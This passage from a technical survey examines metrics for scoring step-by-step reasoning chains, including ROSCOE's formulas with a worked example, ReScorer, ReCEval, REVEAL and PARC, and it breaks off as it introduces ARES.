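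The label "valid but non-reference" addresses the problem with chain A, because the judge can record that a step departs from the reference without being wrong. However, the label doesn't affect the score, because precision is the number of matched steps divided by the total number of steps. If a chain has six matched steps, three valid steps that are not in the reference, and one wrong step, its precision is 0.6, the same as if four steps had been wrong. An evaluator who wants to measure validity could add the three valid non-reference steps to the numerator and get 0.9.

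The judge also had limited grounds for calling an extra step valid, because it saw the chain and one reference but not the problem, and it could use that label only if those two texts justified the step.

Low coverage in this study does not necessarily mean bad reasoning either. The references spell out every operation and average about 6,800 tokens, while the models' outputs average about 450. A model that correctly combines several operations in one sentence gets credit only if the sentence justifies each of them. Gemini-3.1-Flash had the highest precision of the five models and the lowest coverage, as one would expect from a model that writes mostly sound steps but leaves many out. Wu and colleagues checked that the judge's step labels were complete and consistent with one another, but did not compare them with human labels, so it is unknown how many are right.

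The approach also requires rules precise enough for a program to list the valid derivations. Expense policies can be rewritten this way with some effort, but most problems have no reference solution, so an evaluator has only the source and the chain.

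## Scoring steps by similarity and contradiction: ROSCOE

Without a reference solution, an evaluator can still compare a chain with the problem and its steps with one another. Golovneva and colleagues built ROSCOE mainly for this situation. It uses sentence embeddings to measure similarity and an entailment model to look for contradictions. Both models are small, so scoring a chain takes very little compute, and researchers still report ROSCOE scores in 2026. Without a reference, the scores detect redundant steps fairly well but are weak at detecting wrong ones.

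### Eighteen scores in four families

ROSCOE consists of 18 scores in four families, each score designed to range from 0 to 1, where 1 is best. *Semantic alignment* scores match individual steps or tokens with their closest counterparts in another text. *Semantic similarity* scores compare the embeddings of whole steps or whole chains. *Logical inference* scores test for contradictions. *Language coherence* scores measure only how natural the chain's language is, without using the problem.

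| Family | Scores that need no reference | Scores that need a reference solution |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic alignment | Faithfulness-Step, Faithfulness-Token, Info-Step, Repetition-Token | Hallucination, Redundancy, Missing Step, Commonsense, Reasoning Alignment, Semantic Coverage-Step |
| Semantic similarity | Info-Chain, Repetition-Step | Semantic Coverage-Chain |
| Logical inference | Self-Consistency, Source-Consistency | none |
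| Language coherence | Perplexity-Chain, Perplexity-Step, Grammar | none |

Eleven of ROSCOE's 18 scores need no reference. The seven that do include Hallucination, Redundancy, Missing Step and Commonsense, each named after one of the nine types of reasoning error. The Commonsense score drops if a reference step resembles nothing in the source or the chain, on the assumption that the step contains general knowledge the model lacked. Only repetition and grammar errors have reference-free scores named after them. An evaluator who has only the problem and the chain therefore can't compute the Hallucination score, and has to look for hallucinations with more general scores such as Faithfulness-Step.

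### The formulas

For a step hᵢ and the source's sentences s₁, s₂ and so on, the alignment value has the same form as with a reference:

align(hᵢ, s) = (1 + maxⱼ cos(hᵢ, sⱼ))/2

For a chain of N steps and a source of T sentences, the main reference-free scores are:

- Faithfulness-Step = (1/N) Σᵢ align(hᵢ, s)
- Info-Step = [(1/T) Σₜ align(sₜ, h) + (1/N) Σᵢ align(hᵢ, s)]/2
- Repetition-Step = (1 - max cos(hᵢ, hⱼ))/2, over all pairs of steps
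- Self-Consistency = 1 - max p(hᵢ contradicts hⱼ), over all pairs of steps
- Source-Consistency = 1 - max p(hᵢ contradicts sⱼ), over all pairs of a step and a source sentence

Faithfulness-Step is the average similarity between each step and the source sentence closest to it. Info-Step also averages the similarity between each source sentence and its closest step, so it drops if the chain leaves out part of the problem. Because both are averages, one bad step in a long chain barely changes them. The other three scores use only the worst pair. Golovneva and colleagues reason that a contradiction anywhere in a chain means the whole argument has failed.

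Faithfulness-Token uses the embeddings of single tokens as well as those of steps, while Repetition-Token uses token embeddings instead of step embeddings. Info-Chain is (1 + cos(h, s))/2, where h and s are the embeddings of the entire chain and the entire source. For the two perplexity scores, an older language model, GPT-2 Large, estimates the probability of each token from the tokens before it. Perplexity-Chain is 1 divided by the perplexity, which is the geometric mean of these probabilities, so a score of 0.1 means GPT-2 typically assigned the next token a probability of 10%. Grammar is the average, across steps, of a classifier's estimated probability that the step is grammatical.

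The pens problem is small enough to calculate by hand. Suppose the source has two sentences and we are scoring chain B, which adds the 8 pens that Ann gives away. The table shows invented values for the cosine and the probability of contradiction for each pair.

| | "Ann buys 3 boxes of 12 pens and gives away 8." | "How many are left?" |
|---|---|---|
| "Ann has 3 * 12 = 36 pens." | cosine 0.80, contradiction 0.02 | cosine 0.30, contradiction 0.01 |
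| "She gives away 8, so 36 + 8 = 44 pens are left." | cosine 0.70, contradiction 0.15 | cosine 0.50, contradiction 0.05 |

Suppose also that the two steps have a cosine of 0.60 with each other and a contradiction probability of 0.10. Then:

- Faithfulness-Step: the steps' alignments are (1 + 0.80)/2 = 0.90 and (1 + 0.70)/2 = 0.85, and their average is 0.875.
- Info-Step: the source sentences' best cosines are 0.80 and 0.50, which gives alignments of 0.90 and 0.75 and an average of 0.825. The score is (0.825 + 0.875)/2 = 0.85.
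- Repetition-Step: (1 - 0.60)/2 = 0.20.
- Self-Consistency: 1 - 0.10 = 0.90.
- Source-Consistency: 1 - 0.15 = 0.85.

All of these scores except Repetition-Step look good, even though the chain is wrong. If the second step were the correct "36 - 8 = 28 pens are left", its cosine with the first source sentence might rise from 0.70 to 0.71, which would raise Faithfulness-Step from 0.875 to 0.8775.

The low score is misleading too, because neither step repeats the other. Two unrelated steps, with a cosine of 0, would score only 0.5 on Repetition-Step, and two steps about the same pens will always score much lower. A score of 0.20 therefore means something different on this scale than on the others.

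Self-Consistency misses the contradiction in chain B, where someone starts with 36 pens, gives some away and has 44 left. The step that mentions giving pens away is the same step that adds them, and the formula never compares a step with itself. Both consistency scores also ignore the probability of entailment, so an unsupported step such as "Ann's pens are blue" should get nearly full marks on both because it contradicts nothing in the problem.

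### Training the embedding model on perturbed chains

Small changes in similarity are only useful if the embedding model responds to the right ones. This is why Golovneva and colleagues trained SimCSE further, or fine-tuned it. Each training example was a triplet: a source s, its correct solution r, and a version of that solution that a program had altered by one of the rules described earlier. Training minimized the loss

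-log [exp(cos(s, r)/0.05) / Σₓ exp(cos(s, x)/0.05)]

where x runs over the correct and altered solutions of all the problems in the same training batch. The loss is small when the source is much more similar to its own correct solution than to any other text in the batch. Dividing by 0.05 magnifies small differences: a cosine that is higher by 0.1 makes a term about seven times larger. The researchers drew 500,000 samples from each dataset and embedded every chain as a whole.

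ROSCOE describes its scores as "unsupervised", meaning that they use only the source and the chain. That is true when the finished metric is applied. But in machine learning the word usually means that training used no labels, and here the training data included hundreds of thousands of solutions labeled as correct or altered. It is more accurate to say that the scores based on the fine-tuned model need no reference during scoring, because the model has already learned from reference solutions to other problems.

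The perturbed chains used for testing came from problems that were new to the model, but most of its training problems came from the same six datasets, and the program had altered both sets by the same rules. The model had clearly learned to recognize these alterations. On MATH, when the program replaced a random operation, Info-Chain had a Somers' D of 0.051 with the ordinary SimCSE model and 0.757 with the fine-tuned one. For shuffled steps, D rose from 0.034 to 0.746.

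The fine-tuned embeddings captured much less about the errors that language models make. On model-written chains from GSM8K, which was not among the training datasets, the same score with these embeddings had a D of 0.103 for logic errors and 0.080 for factual errors, neither statistically distinguishable from zero.

### Results without a reference

The table gives the range of D across datasets for each family of scores, using the fine-tuned embeddings. As in the original paper, the value for each dataset is the highest D across all scores in the family and all types of error.

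| Family | Six perturbed datasets | Five human-labeled datasets |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic alignment | 0.763 to 1.000 | 0.337 to 0.578 |
| Semantic similarity | 0.624 to 1.000 | 0.411 to 0.824 |
| Logical inference | 0.289 to 0.917 | 0.345 to 0.584 |
| Language coherence | 0.359 to 0.859 | -0.212 to 0.517 |

Golovneva and colleagues acknowledge that the values on human-labeled chains are moderate, and suggest this is because evaluating step-by-step reasoning is hard for neural models. But even these values overstate ROSCOE's performance, because most of them come from the same kind of score and the same kind of fault.

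On four of the six perturbed datasets, the alignment family's value comes from Repetition-Token and the perturbation in which the program inserts a copy of a step directly after the original. The two copies have nearly identical embeddings, so the score is close to 0. A program that searched for duplicate sentences would detect this error at least as well. On the human-labeled chains, all five of the similarity family's values and four of the alignment family's come from a repetition score detecting redundancy. Annotators found a redundant step in only 86 of the 965 chains, and a redundant step is by definition true, so it lengthens a chain without making it wrong.

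Results for individual error types are more informative. These are the values of D on GSM8K, again with the fine-tuned embeddings:

| Human judgement | Chains with the error | Faithfulness-Step | Info-Step | Repetition-Step | Self-Consistency | Source-Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall quality | (rated 1 to 5) | 0.012 | 0.059 | 0.199 | 0.283 | 0.108 |
| Logic errors | 57 of 200 | -0.024 | 0.031 | 0.152 | 0.219 | 0.082 |
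| Factual errors | 56 of 200 | 0.014 | 0.082 | 0.145 | 0.345 | 0.172 |
| Commonsense errors | 58 of 200 | 0.097 | 0.178 | 0.168 | 0.177 | -0.019 |
| Missing step | 81 of 200 | 0.027 | 0.108 | 0.222 | 0.223 | 0.097 |
| Redundancy | 13 of 200 | -0.019 | 0.059 | 0.514 | 0.354 | 0.030 |

Faithfulness-Step is supposed to show whether the model misread the problem or misused its information, which the annotators recorded as a factual error. Its D of 0.014 means it orders about 51% of pairs correctly, compared with 50% for guessing. Self-Consistency does best on factual errors, at about 67%, although its formula doesn't use the source.

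### What repetition and contradiction scores pick up

Oddly, Self-Consistency, which checks for contradictions between steps, finds factual errors better than a check for contradictions with the problem. It is also related to redundancy more reliably than to logic errors. On DROP, CosmosQA and SemEval, its D is 0.584, 0.417 and 0.372 for redundancy, but only 0.187, 0.192 and -0.091 for logic errors. A redundant step is not a contradiction, so something else must explain why the score is related to redundancy.

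Chain length is a likely candidate. Self-Consistency and Repetition-Step depend on the worst pair of steps, so adding a step can lower these scores but never raise them. Longer chains therefore tend to score lower whatever they contain. They are also more likely to include a redundant step, and on harder problems they have more opportunities to go wrong.

The results for missing steps fit this explanation. When the program removed a step from the short chains in EQASC (commonsense questions), both repetition scores had a D of -1.000, meaning every incomplete chain scored higher than every complete one. On e-SNLI and CosmosQA, model-written chains with a missing step also tended to score higher on Repetition-Step, with D at -0.433 and -0.244. Golovneva and colleagues did not compare chains of equal length, so it is unclear how much of the positive results on GSM8K would remain if they had.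 An evaluator could test whether these scores do better than a simple count of steps.

Contradiction scores detect some contradictions. When the program negated a step, Source-Consistency had a D of 0.778 on EQASC, whose steps are ordinary sentences about everyday facts. Its D was only 0.215 on MATH and 0.316 on AQUA, both mathematics datasets. Entailment models learn mostly from pairs of plain sentences, which look very different from a wrong equation.

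ROSCOE's most important gap is in detecting missing steps, which are by far the most common error in model-written chains. Golovneva and colleagues acknowledge that it does not identify them consistently without a reference. With fine-tuned embeddings, the best D for removed steps was 0.437 on EntailmentBank (science explanations) and 0.216 on MATH, and no score had a significantly positive D on AQUA. This is expected from the formulas, because deleting a step leaves the remaining steps just as close to the source and creates no contradictions.

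The fluency scores can even correlate negatively with quality. On GSM8K, Perplexity-Chain had a D of -0.332 for overall quality and -0.408 for missing steps, so annotators tended to prefer chains that were less predictable to GPT-2. One reason may be that repetitive text is easy to predict. When the program repeated a step in EQASC, D was -0.690.

### Why similarity to the source is not support

The appendix of *ROSCOE* includes several incorrectly scored chains that show why Faithfulness-Step and related scores do so badly on factual errors. In one GSM8K problem, Rory orders two sandwiches at $7.50 each, two bags of chips at $1.50 each and two cookies at $1.00 each, with a 20% delivery fee and a $5 tip. The model adds up the price of one of each item, gets $10, and ends with a total of $17 instead of $29. This chain's Faithfulness-Token score is 0.801, among the highest in the dataset. Every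 step is about the same things as the problem, and the missing factor of two hardly affects the similarity.

A correct step can also score low because it says something new. One chain in ProofWriter, a dataset of formal rules written in English, reads: "Gary is red. All red things are nice. Gary is nice." The first two steps are in the source, and the third follows from them. The chain's Faithfulness-Step score is 0.740, the lowest of all the unaltered chains, because the conclusion lowers the average. The purpose of reasoning is to draw conclusions that the source doesn't state, so a score that rewards closeness to the source favors chains that mostly copy. The DROP chain that copies most of the passage about Peter the Great has an Info-Step score of 0.966.

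The effect of a negation depends on where it falls. In one EntailmentBank chain, the program negated a step that restated a source sentence about the phases of the moon, and Info-Chain dropped to 0.542. In another, it negated the conclusion, so that hunting a population down to zero means "the animal will not be extinct", and the chain still scored 0.983. Golovneva and colleagues explain that this conclusion shares no wording with the source. The fine-tuned model detects contradictions well when a step resembles a source sentence, but the last step of an argument often has no similar sentence in the source.

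A step's support often comes from several facts together. "Gary is nice" needs both the sentence about Gary and the rule about red things. ROSCOE's alignment value uses only the closest sentence, and it would be about the same for "Gary is not nice". *Knowledge or Reasoning?*, a 2025 study of medical and mathematical reasoning, similarly objects that resemblance to the question is a poor test of a step, because models often rely on what they already know or have deduced earlier. It also reports that existing metrics of this kind gave similar scores to models that differed in ability. BERTScore had the same weakness on *HOLogicBench*.

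The repetition and contradiction scores also fail in some cases. In one GSM8K problem, Mary has two potted plants on each of 40 window ledges, receives 18 more and gives away one from each ledge. The model's solution is correct, with four short steps that calculate 80, 98, 40 and 58 plants. Its Repetition-Step score is 0.001, as low as the scores of chains that do repeat themselves. The formula implies that two of its steps have a cosine similarity of 0.998, although they describe different calculations. In an e-SNLI chain, the model denies that people in a queue for beer and curry are standing in line, because they are "not just standing in line". Its Source-Consistency score is 0.976, close to perfect, although the annotators marked a factual error and a human reader can easily see the contradiction.

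### ReScorer: fitting the scores to human judgement

Perhaps the individual scores are weak but contain enough information when someone combines them properly. Mohta, de Silva and colleagues (2024) tested this idea at Amazon in *ReScorer*. They had a language model, Claude v1, explain why products did or did not belong to categories such as "cooking thermometers". Human annotators then rated the explanations. ReScorer takes 14 ROSCOE scores x₁, …, x₁₄ for an explanation and combines them by logistic regression:

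P(good) = 1/(1 + exp(-(b + w₁x₁ + … + w₁₄x₁₄)))

The weights w and the constant b come from labeled examples, so the method needs human ratings but no written references. A weight can be negative, which allows the combination to use a score that tends to be lower for better explanations in a particular task. Mohta and colleagues found good explanations with low scores. One that distinguished glue guns from glue bars had low repetition scores because it kept using the same words, and others had low grammar scores because they quoted badly written product descriptions.

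Only 52 of the 2,962 explanations had a low rating, which was too few to learn from, so the researchers made more bad examples by pairing products with explanations written for other products. In the "easy" mismatches, the explanation usually came from a different classification task, and in the "hard" ones it came from the same task but a different product. They used 80% of the data for training and the rest for testing. The table gives Somers' D on the test set, including the result for a judge model, Claude v2, which rated each explanation as good or bad several times.

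| Method | Human ratings only | With easy mismatches | With hard mismatches | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of ROSCOE scores | 0.214 | -0.017 | 0.065 | 0.021 |
| Best single ROSCOE score | 0.124 | -0.003 | 0.069 | 0.031 |
| Judge model | 0.229 | 0.849 | 0.263 | 0.547 |
| ReScorer | -0.111 | 0.962 | 0.293 | 0.620 |

On the full test set, ReScorer reaches a D of 0.62, compared with 0.55 for the judge model and 0.03 for ROSCOE. Mohta and colleagues describe these gains as 7% and 59%, but the figures are absolute differences in D. ReScorer costs $225 per million explanations, about a ninth of the judge model's $2,000.

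The improvement over plain ROSCOE is very large and shows that a simple average can hide useful information. However, most of it comes from detecting explanations that belong to a different task, which similarity scores should be good at. On the hard mismatches ReScorer is only slightly ahead of the judge, at 0.293, and on human ratings alone its D is negative. That last figure is very noisy, since a fifth of 52 is only about ten bad explanations, and random scores gave -0.308 on the same data. When the researchers trained ReScorer without the mismatches, it reached 0.219 on human ratings, about as good as the judge, but only 0.190 on the full test set. The weights therefore depend heavily on which errors the training data contains, and a different task would need new ones. Mohta and colleagues also note that detecting a subtly wrong explanation can require solving the classification problem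 itself, which they do not expect a combination of ROSCOE scores to do.

### ROSCOE on chains from newer models

All of ROSCOE's original results on model-written chains come from GPT-3 and other models of that time. Those chains were a few sentences long, and their errors were often obvious. The results are weak evidence of how the scores behave on chains from current models, and later papers that report ROSCOE scores mostly assume the metric is valid.

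For example, *Correct Prediction, Wrong Steps?* (2026) uses ROSCOE to evaluate CRAFT, a method that rewrites models' chains using a knowledge graph. The rewritten chains scored better than the originals on Faithfulness, Grammar, Perplexity and Discourse (another name for Source-Consistency) in all eight settings. This is decent evidence that the new chains are more fluent and stay closer to the wording of the problem, but weak evidence that their steps are more often correct, given how these scores performed on GSM8K.

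*ChartQA-X* (2025) combines nine ROSCOE scores to rate explanations of charts, using hand-chosen weights. Four scores for similarity to the source receive 65% of the total weight, and the two contradiction scores receive 20%. It leaves out the repetition scores. The human-labeled results would support nearly the opposite choices, although charts are a different task and might need different weights.

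*Critical or Compliant?* (2025) uses ROSCOE more cautiously, only to confirm that the scores change as expected after errors are inserted into a chain. The unaltered chain serves as the reference. Omitting a premise changed the Missing Step score strongly and left Self-Consistency almost unchanged. The paper reports the change in each score and does not treat the absolute value as a measure of quality.

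Anyone comparing published ROSCOE scores also has to check how the researchers computed them. *Critical or Compliant?* used the default embedding model, all-mpnet-base-v2, whereas the headline ROSCOE results came from a fine-tuned SimCSE model. Mohta and colleagues used a third model. The direction of a score can also differ. In the original formulas a higher value is better, but *Rethinking Human Preference Evaluation of LLM Rationales* (2025) describes the repetition score as the maximum similarity between steps and the consistency scores as the maximum probability of contradiction, which would make a higher value worse.

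Nandi, Saxena and Chakraborty (2026) ran the most direct test on newer chains in *Markovian ODE-guided scoring can assess the quality of offline reasoning traces*. They had five models, including the open-weight GPT-OSS-20B and three models distilled from DeepSeek-R1, write chains on 8,600 political and other factual claims. They then degraded the chains to different degrees and measured whether each metric's scores fell accordingly. Across the five models, D was between 0.10 and 0.13 for ROSCOE's alignment and similarity families, between 0.01 and 0.05 for logical inference, and between -0.02 and 0.02 for language coherence.

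Nandi and colleagues also compared the scores with human judgements on four existing datasets. On GSM8K, all four ROSCOE families had a slightly negative D, between -0.02 and -0.05. On ProofWriter they did better, averaging 0.211. The test seems to have been difficult for every metric, since a prompted judge model scored 0.003 on GSM8K and the researchers' own metric only 0.186. The researchers also had an interest in showing that existing metrics perform badly. Even so, ROSCOE's values are low enough that a practitioner should test it on some labeled examples before relying on it for newer chains.

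The formulas suggest that ROSCOE will be less reliable on long chains, in which a model tries several approaches and goes back when one fails. A chain of five steps has 10 pairs of steps, but a chain of 200 steps has 19,900. If the entailment model wrongly reported a contradiction in one pair out of 1,000, the longer chain would have about 20 false alarms, and one is enough to bring Self-Consistency close to 0. Other contradictions would be real but harmless. A model that writes "44 pens are left" and then corrects it to 28 contradicts itself, so it gets a lower score than a model that stops at 44.

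## Testing whether each step follows and adds information: ReCEval and later entailment methods

ROSCOE uses its entailment model only to look for contradictions, so a step with no support can still score well. *ReCEval* (Prasad, Saha and colleagues, 2023) sets a stricter test by treating a chain as an informal proof, in which every step should follow from what came before (correctness) and bring the chain closer to its answer (informativeness). These properties roughly match validity and utility. ReCEval detects wrong steps clearly better than ROSCOE when a program inserted the errors, but only slightly better when a model made them.

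### Splitting a step into premises and a conclusion

A sentence often contains both a conclusion and the reason for it, as in "She gives away 8, so 36 - 8 = 28 pens are left." Prasad and colleagues therefore split each step into smaller claims, which they call reasoning content units. They find these units with a semantic role labeling model, which identifies who does what in each clause. Simple rules then pick out the conclusion, which is normally the last unit in the sentence, but a unit directly after "because" or "since" counts as a premise.

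The basic correctness score is the probability that the premises entail the conclusion, according to an entailment model:

entailment score = p(premises entail conclusion)

If the premises neither support nor contradict the conclusion, the score is low. For example, "Ann buys pens, so her brother is tall" should score low.

The test is too strict for much ordinary writing. In the pens step, the only premise is that Ann gives away 8. The 36 comes from the previous step, so even the correct conclusion does not follow from the premise alone. Prasad and colleagues therefore also use a looser score, which measures how much the premises help a language model predict the conclusion:

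prediction score = log g(conclusion | premises) - log g′(conclusion)

Both g and g′ are versions of T5-large, a small text-generating model, but only g takes the premises as input. The score is positive if the premises make the conclusion more probable. Prasad and colleagues trained both versions on steps from human-written chains, so this score, like ROSCOE's fine-tuned embeddings, depends on reference solutions to other problems.

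The third correctness score looks for contradictions with earlier material:

consistency score = 1 - max p(r contradicts conclusion)

where r is each sentence of the source and each earlier conclusion in turn. Because the formula considers one statement at a time, it can miss an error that only shows when someone combines several facts. "Ann has 36 pens" and "44 pens are left" are compatible until a reader adds that Ann gave pens away and bought no more. Prasad and colleagues also tried joining all the earlier material into a single premise. This raised Somers' D for swapped statements from 0.16 to 0.22 and made almost no difference for other errors.

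### Information gain

A chain could pass all these tests by repeating true statements and getting nowhere. To measure whether a step helps, Prasad and colleagues calculate how much it raises the log-probability of the answer:

gain of step i = log p(answer | steps 1 to i) - log p(answer | steps 1 to i - 1)

Suppose a language model gives the answer a probability of 0.2 after one step and 0.5 after two. The second step's gain is ln 0.5 - ln 0.2 = ln 2.5 = 0.92. If a third step only repeats the second, the probability might stay at 0.5, for a gain of 0. If the third step is a distraction and the probability falls to 0.4, its gain is ln 0.4 - ln 0.5 = ln 0.8 = -0.22.

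"The answer" in this formula is the one the chain reached, since a reference-free metric has no correct answer to use. A step towards a wrong answer can therefore score well. In chain B, the step "36 + 8 = 44 pens are left" makes the answer 44 much more probable, so its gain should be high, even though Ann has 28 pens left. An evaluator who knows the correct answer could calculate the gain towards that answer instead, which would be closer to a measure of utility.

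Gains are also hard to compare between problems because Prasad and colleagues average the log-probability over all the tokens the model has to predict. On GSM8K, those tokens are the whole question followed by the chain's answer, and the model sees only steps from the chain. If there are 20 tokens and a step changes only the probability of the answer, a gain of 0.92 shrinks to 0.92/20 = 0.046. A step could also produce a gain by mentioning boxes and pens, which makes the wording of the question easier to guess.

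Every step had a positive gain in 72.7% of human-written chains from EntailmentBank, compared with 35% to 39% of chains into which Prasad and colleagues had inserted a repeated, paraphrased or irrelevant step. Some of the steps without a positive gain in the human-written chains may prepare for a later step. When Prasad and colleagues treated every two consecutive steps as a unit, every pair had a positive gain in 87.7% of the human-written chains, but also in about 70% of the altered ones.

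Information gain avoids some of the false alarms that ROSCOE's repetition scores produce. The correct solution about Mary's potted plants has a repetition score near zero, which wrongly marks it as repetitive, but its information gain is 0.68. Another GSM8K chain calculates the volume of three boxes as 360 cubic inches and then pointlessly multiplies by 1. Its lowest information gain is 0.12, but its repetition score is 0.46, much higher than Mary's.

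### ReCEval's results

Prasad and colleagues used altered chains from EntailmentBank and the human-labeled chains from *ROSCOE*. Unlike *ROSCOE*, they altered only the conclusions in the EntailmentBank chains. A correct EntailmentBank chain copies sentences from the source and then draws conclusions that the source does not contain. If a program alters a copied sentence, a similarity score can detect the change just because the sentence no longer matches the source.

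This made the test much harder for ROSCOE. The D of its alignment scores fell from 0.85 to 0.62 for hallucinations and from 0.92 to 0.40 for negations. In one chain, the conclusion is that the Moon orbits the Earth, because moons orbit planets and the Earth is a planet. When Prasad and colleagues negated that conclusion, ROSCOE's similarity score fell only from 0.86 to 0.67, while ReCEval's correctness score fell from 0.91 to 0.25.

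The table gives D for the best ReCEval score and the best reference-free ROSCOE score in each row. A chain's ReCEval score is the score of its worst step.

| Chains | Error or judgement | Best ReCEval | Best ROSCOE |
|---|---|---|---|
| EntailmentBank, altered | Hallucination | 0.89 | 0.62 |
| EntailmentBank, altered | Negation | 0.88 | 0.82 |
| EntailmentBank, altered | Premise and conclusion swapped | 0.39 | 0.22 |
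| EntailmentBank, altered | Repeated step | 0.68 or less | 0.83 |
| EntailmentBank, altered | Irrelevant step | 0.67 | 0.54 |
| GSM8K, human labels | Overall quality | 0.36 | 0.28 |
| GSM8K, human labels | Logic errors | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| GSM8K, human labels | Factual errors | 0.37 | 0.34 |
| GSM8K, human labels | Redundancy | 0.55 | 0.51 |

For repeated steps, ReCEval's D is 0.66 for exact copies and 0.68 for paraphrases. ROSCOE's D drops from 0.83 for exact copies to 0.64 for paraphrases.

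These figures come from more than one ReCEval score. The 0.89 for hallucinations comes from the prediction score, while the stricter entailment score reaches 0.71. But the prediction score has a D of only 0.14 for negations, probably because adding "not" leaves most of the conclusion's words as predictable as before. The consistency score does best on negations, at 0.88. Prasad and colleagues picked the best score for each error after seeing the labels, so an evaluator who does not know which errors to expect should check all the scores and expect somewhat worse results.

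The improvement on GSM8K is small. A D of 0.25 for logic errors means ReCEval correctly orders about 62% of pairs, compared with 61% for ROSCOE. ROUGE-L reached 79% with a reference solution. ReCEval is the better choice without references, but it still misses most of what a reference would reveal.

Some of the remaining weakness comes from splitting steps badly. EntailmentBank has human-made proof trees that show which statements support each conclusion. When Prasad and colleagues took the units from these trees, the entailment score's D rose from 0.71 to 0.89 for hallucinations, from 0.84 to 0.94 for negations and from 0.37 to 0.54 for swaps. The entailment model was the same, so it can judge these steps much better when given the right premises. But a proof tree is a kind of reference solution, and an evaluator usually has to find the premises without one.

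### Entailment models on REVEAL

Even with the right premises, the method needs an entailment model that can recognize a valid inference. EntailmentBank is a favorable test of this because its steps are plain sentences much like those in the models' training data. *A Chain-of-Thought Is as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (Jacovi, Bitton and colleagues, 2024) introduced a more varied test called REVEAL, and the entailment model tested on it did badly at recognizing valid inferences.

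The main part of REVEAL contains 1,002 chains with 3,360 steps, which three language models wrote in answer to 704 questions. Some questions require facts about sports or several linked facts from Wikipedia, and others ask for estimates, such as how much water a school uses in a week. Annotators labeled each step in up to four ways:

- whether it is relevant to the question
- whether it introduces a fact, draws an inference, or does both
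- for facts, whether a Wikipedia paragraph fully supports, partly supports or contradicts the step, or does none of these
- for inferences, whether the step follows from the question and the previous steps

Annotators judged facts and inferences as separate tasks. If a chain gives a wrong population for Texas and concludes that Texas has more people than California, the conclusion counts as a correct inference as long as it follows from the stated numbers. Researchers can therefore test a metric on groundedness and validity separately.

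Five people labeled each step, but they often disagreed. Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement that is 1 when everyone agrees and 0 at chance level, was 0.49 for facts and 0.46 for inferences. Jacovi and colleagues moved the 18% of chains with the least agreement to a separate collection and did not use them to test metrics.

They then compared an 11-billion-parameter entailment model, based on T5, with four prompted language models, some of them far larger. They scored each model by macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for each class of step. The entailment model was best at deciding whether a paragraph supported a fact, scoring 88.4 compared with 85.9 for the best prompted model, PaLM-2-L. It was worst at judging inferences, scoring 47.3, while the prompted models scored between 59.4 and 77.6. About 80% of the inferences were correct, so labeling every inference correct would have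 scored about 44.

The entailment model tended to reject valid inferences, and the prompted models tended to accept invalid ones. Jacovi and colleagues conclude that training on simple factual claims does not prepare a model for more complex logic. A different cut-off might have improved the entailment model's result, since macro-F1, unlike Somers' D, depends on the cut-off chosen. The test also used whole steps instead of dividing them into premises and conclusions, as ReCEval does. But a gap of at least 12 points is hard to dismiss, and it shows that success at matching facts to a source is weak evidence that a model can check reasoning.

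### Errors inherited from earlier steps

Entailment raises another problem, which better models alone cannot solve. If a chain miscalculates "3 * 12 = 38" and continues "38 - 8 = 30", an entailment model that takes all earlier steps as premises should label the second step as entailed, even though the correct result is 28.

Datasets label such steps differently. Jacovi and colleagues leave a step's logic label undefined if it follows a faulty inference, although they judge inferences from false facts. *Verify to Amplify* (2026), a theoretical study of step checking, defines the task so that a checker may return any verdict once an earlier step is faulty.

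*AudioProcessBench* (2026), a benchmark of reasoning about sound recordings, makes a finer distinction between restating an earlier error and relying on it. If a chain falsely reports a dog's bark, a later step that only restates the reasoning so far can still count as correct, but a step that uses the bark to choose an answer counts as incorrect, with the same error type as the original mistake.

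The right label for a step depends on how it will be used. To find where a model went wrong, a reader needs the first faulty step, and a list of its consequences adds little. But a reader who wants to use the intermediate conclusions needs to know that 30 is wrong, even if the subtraction is correct. A single label per step can serve both purposes only if it distinguishes new errors from inherited ones.

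### Linking each step to its premises

Mukherjee, Chinta and colleagues (2025) make this distinction explicit in *Premise-Augmented Reasoning Chains Improve Error Identification in Math Reasoning with LLMs* by linking each step to the earlier steps it directly relies on. They call the result a premise-augmented reasoning chain, or PARC. A step's premises should be sufficient to check it, and removing any one of them should make the check impossible.

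The method has three stages:

1. A language model reads the chain up to a given step and lists that step's premises.
2. The model checks the step for miscalculations by itself, and then for logical consistency with its premises only.
3. A program follows the links. If a step passed both checks but relies on a faulty step, the program labels it an "accumulation error".

In the pens example, "3 * 12 = 38" is an error of its own and "38 - 8 = 30" is an accumulation error. A later step such as "12 is more than 8, so one full box would have been enough" is still correct because it does not rely on the 38. A method that discarded everything after the first mistake would lose this information.

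Mukherjee and colleagues tested the method on reasoning chains that Llama 3.1 8B wrote for problems from four mathematics datasets. GPT-4o found 94% of the premises on GSM8K and 90% on MATH. Missing a premise usually does more harm than including an unnecessary one, because an error inherited from the missed premise goes unnoticed. Asking about every pair of steps separately took more queries and gave worse results overall.

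The table shows how often two models chose the right label for steps in GSM8K chains with wrong answers. "All steps" means the model saw the whole chain so far and had to choose the label directly.

| Model and context | Correct steps | New errors | Inherited errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, all steps | 95.8% | 48.2% | 13.2% |
| GPT-4o, premises only | 94.2% | 55.1% | 44.9% |
| Llama 3.1 70B, all steps | 96.8% | 60.9% | 12.0% |
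| Llama 3.1 70B, premises only | 88.8% | 75.3% | 57.5% |

PARC's large improvement on inherited errors comes partly from the program, which uses the links between steps to determine where an error has spread, so the model doesn't have to. The smaller improvement on new errors is better evidence that hiding irrelevant steps helps a model judge reasoning, although the prompts also differed.

Restricting the context also led models to reject more correct steps. On MATH chains with correct answers, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 98.6% to 91.8%. Llama 3.1 8B's fell from 90.6% to 51.0%, which made its overall accuracy on MATH worse than without the method. The benefits may therefore depend on having a fairly strong model. The labels came from another model, o1-preview. Two of the researchers checked 71 samples and disagreed with five of its error labels.

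A conclusion drawn from a false premise can still be true. "Ann had more than 20 pens to begin with" follows from the mistaken 38, but it is true because three boxes of 12 hold 36 pens. If the chain derives the claim from the 38, PARC labels it an accumulation error. The label fairly describes how the chain reached the claim, but it could mislead a reader into thinking the claim is false.

### Accepting earlier steps with a probability

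*Probabilistic Soundness Guarantees in LLM Reasoning Chains* (You, Xue and colleagues, 2025) introduces ARES, which tests whether a step follows from the source and the earlier steps that passed. ARES needs no explicit links. In the example above, it could reject the 38 and still find that the source supports "more than 20 pens."

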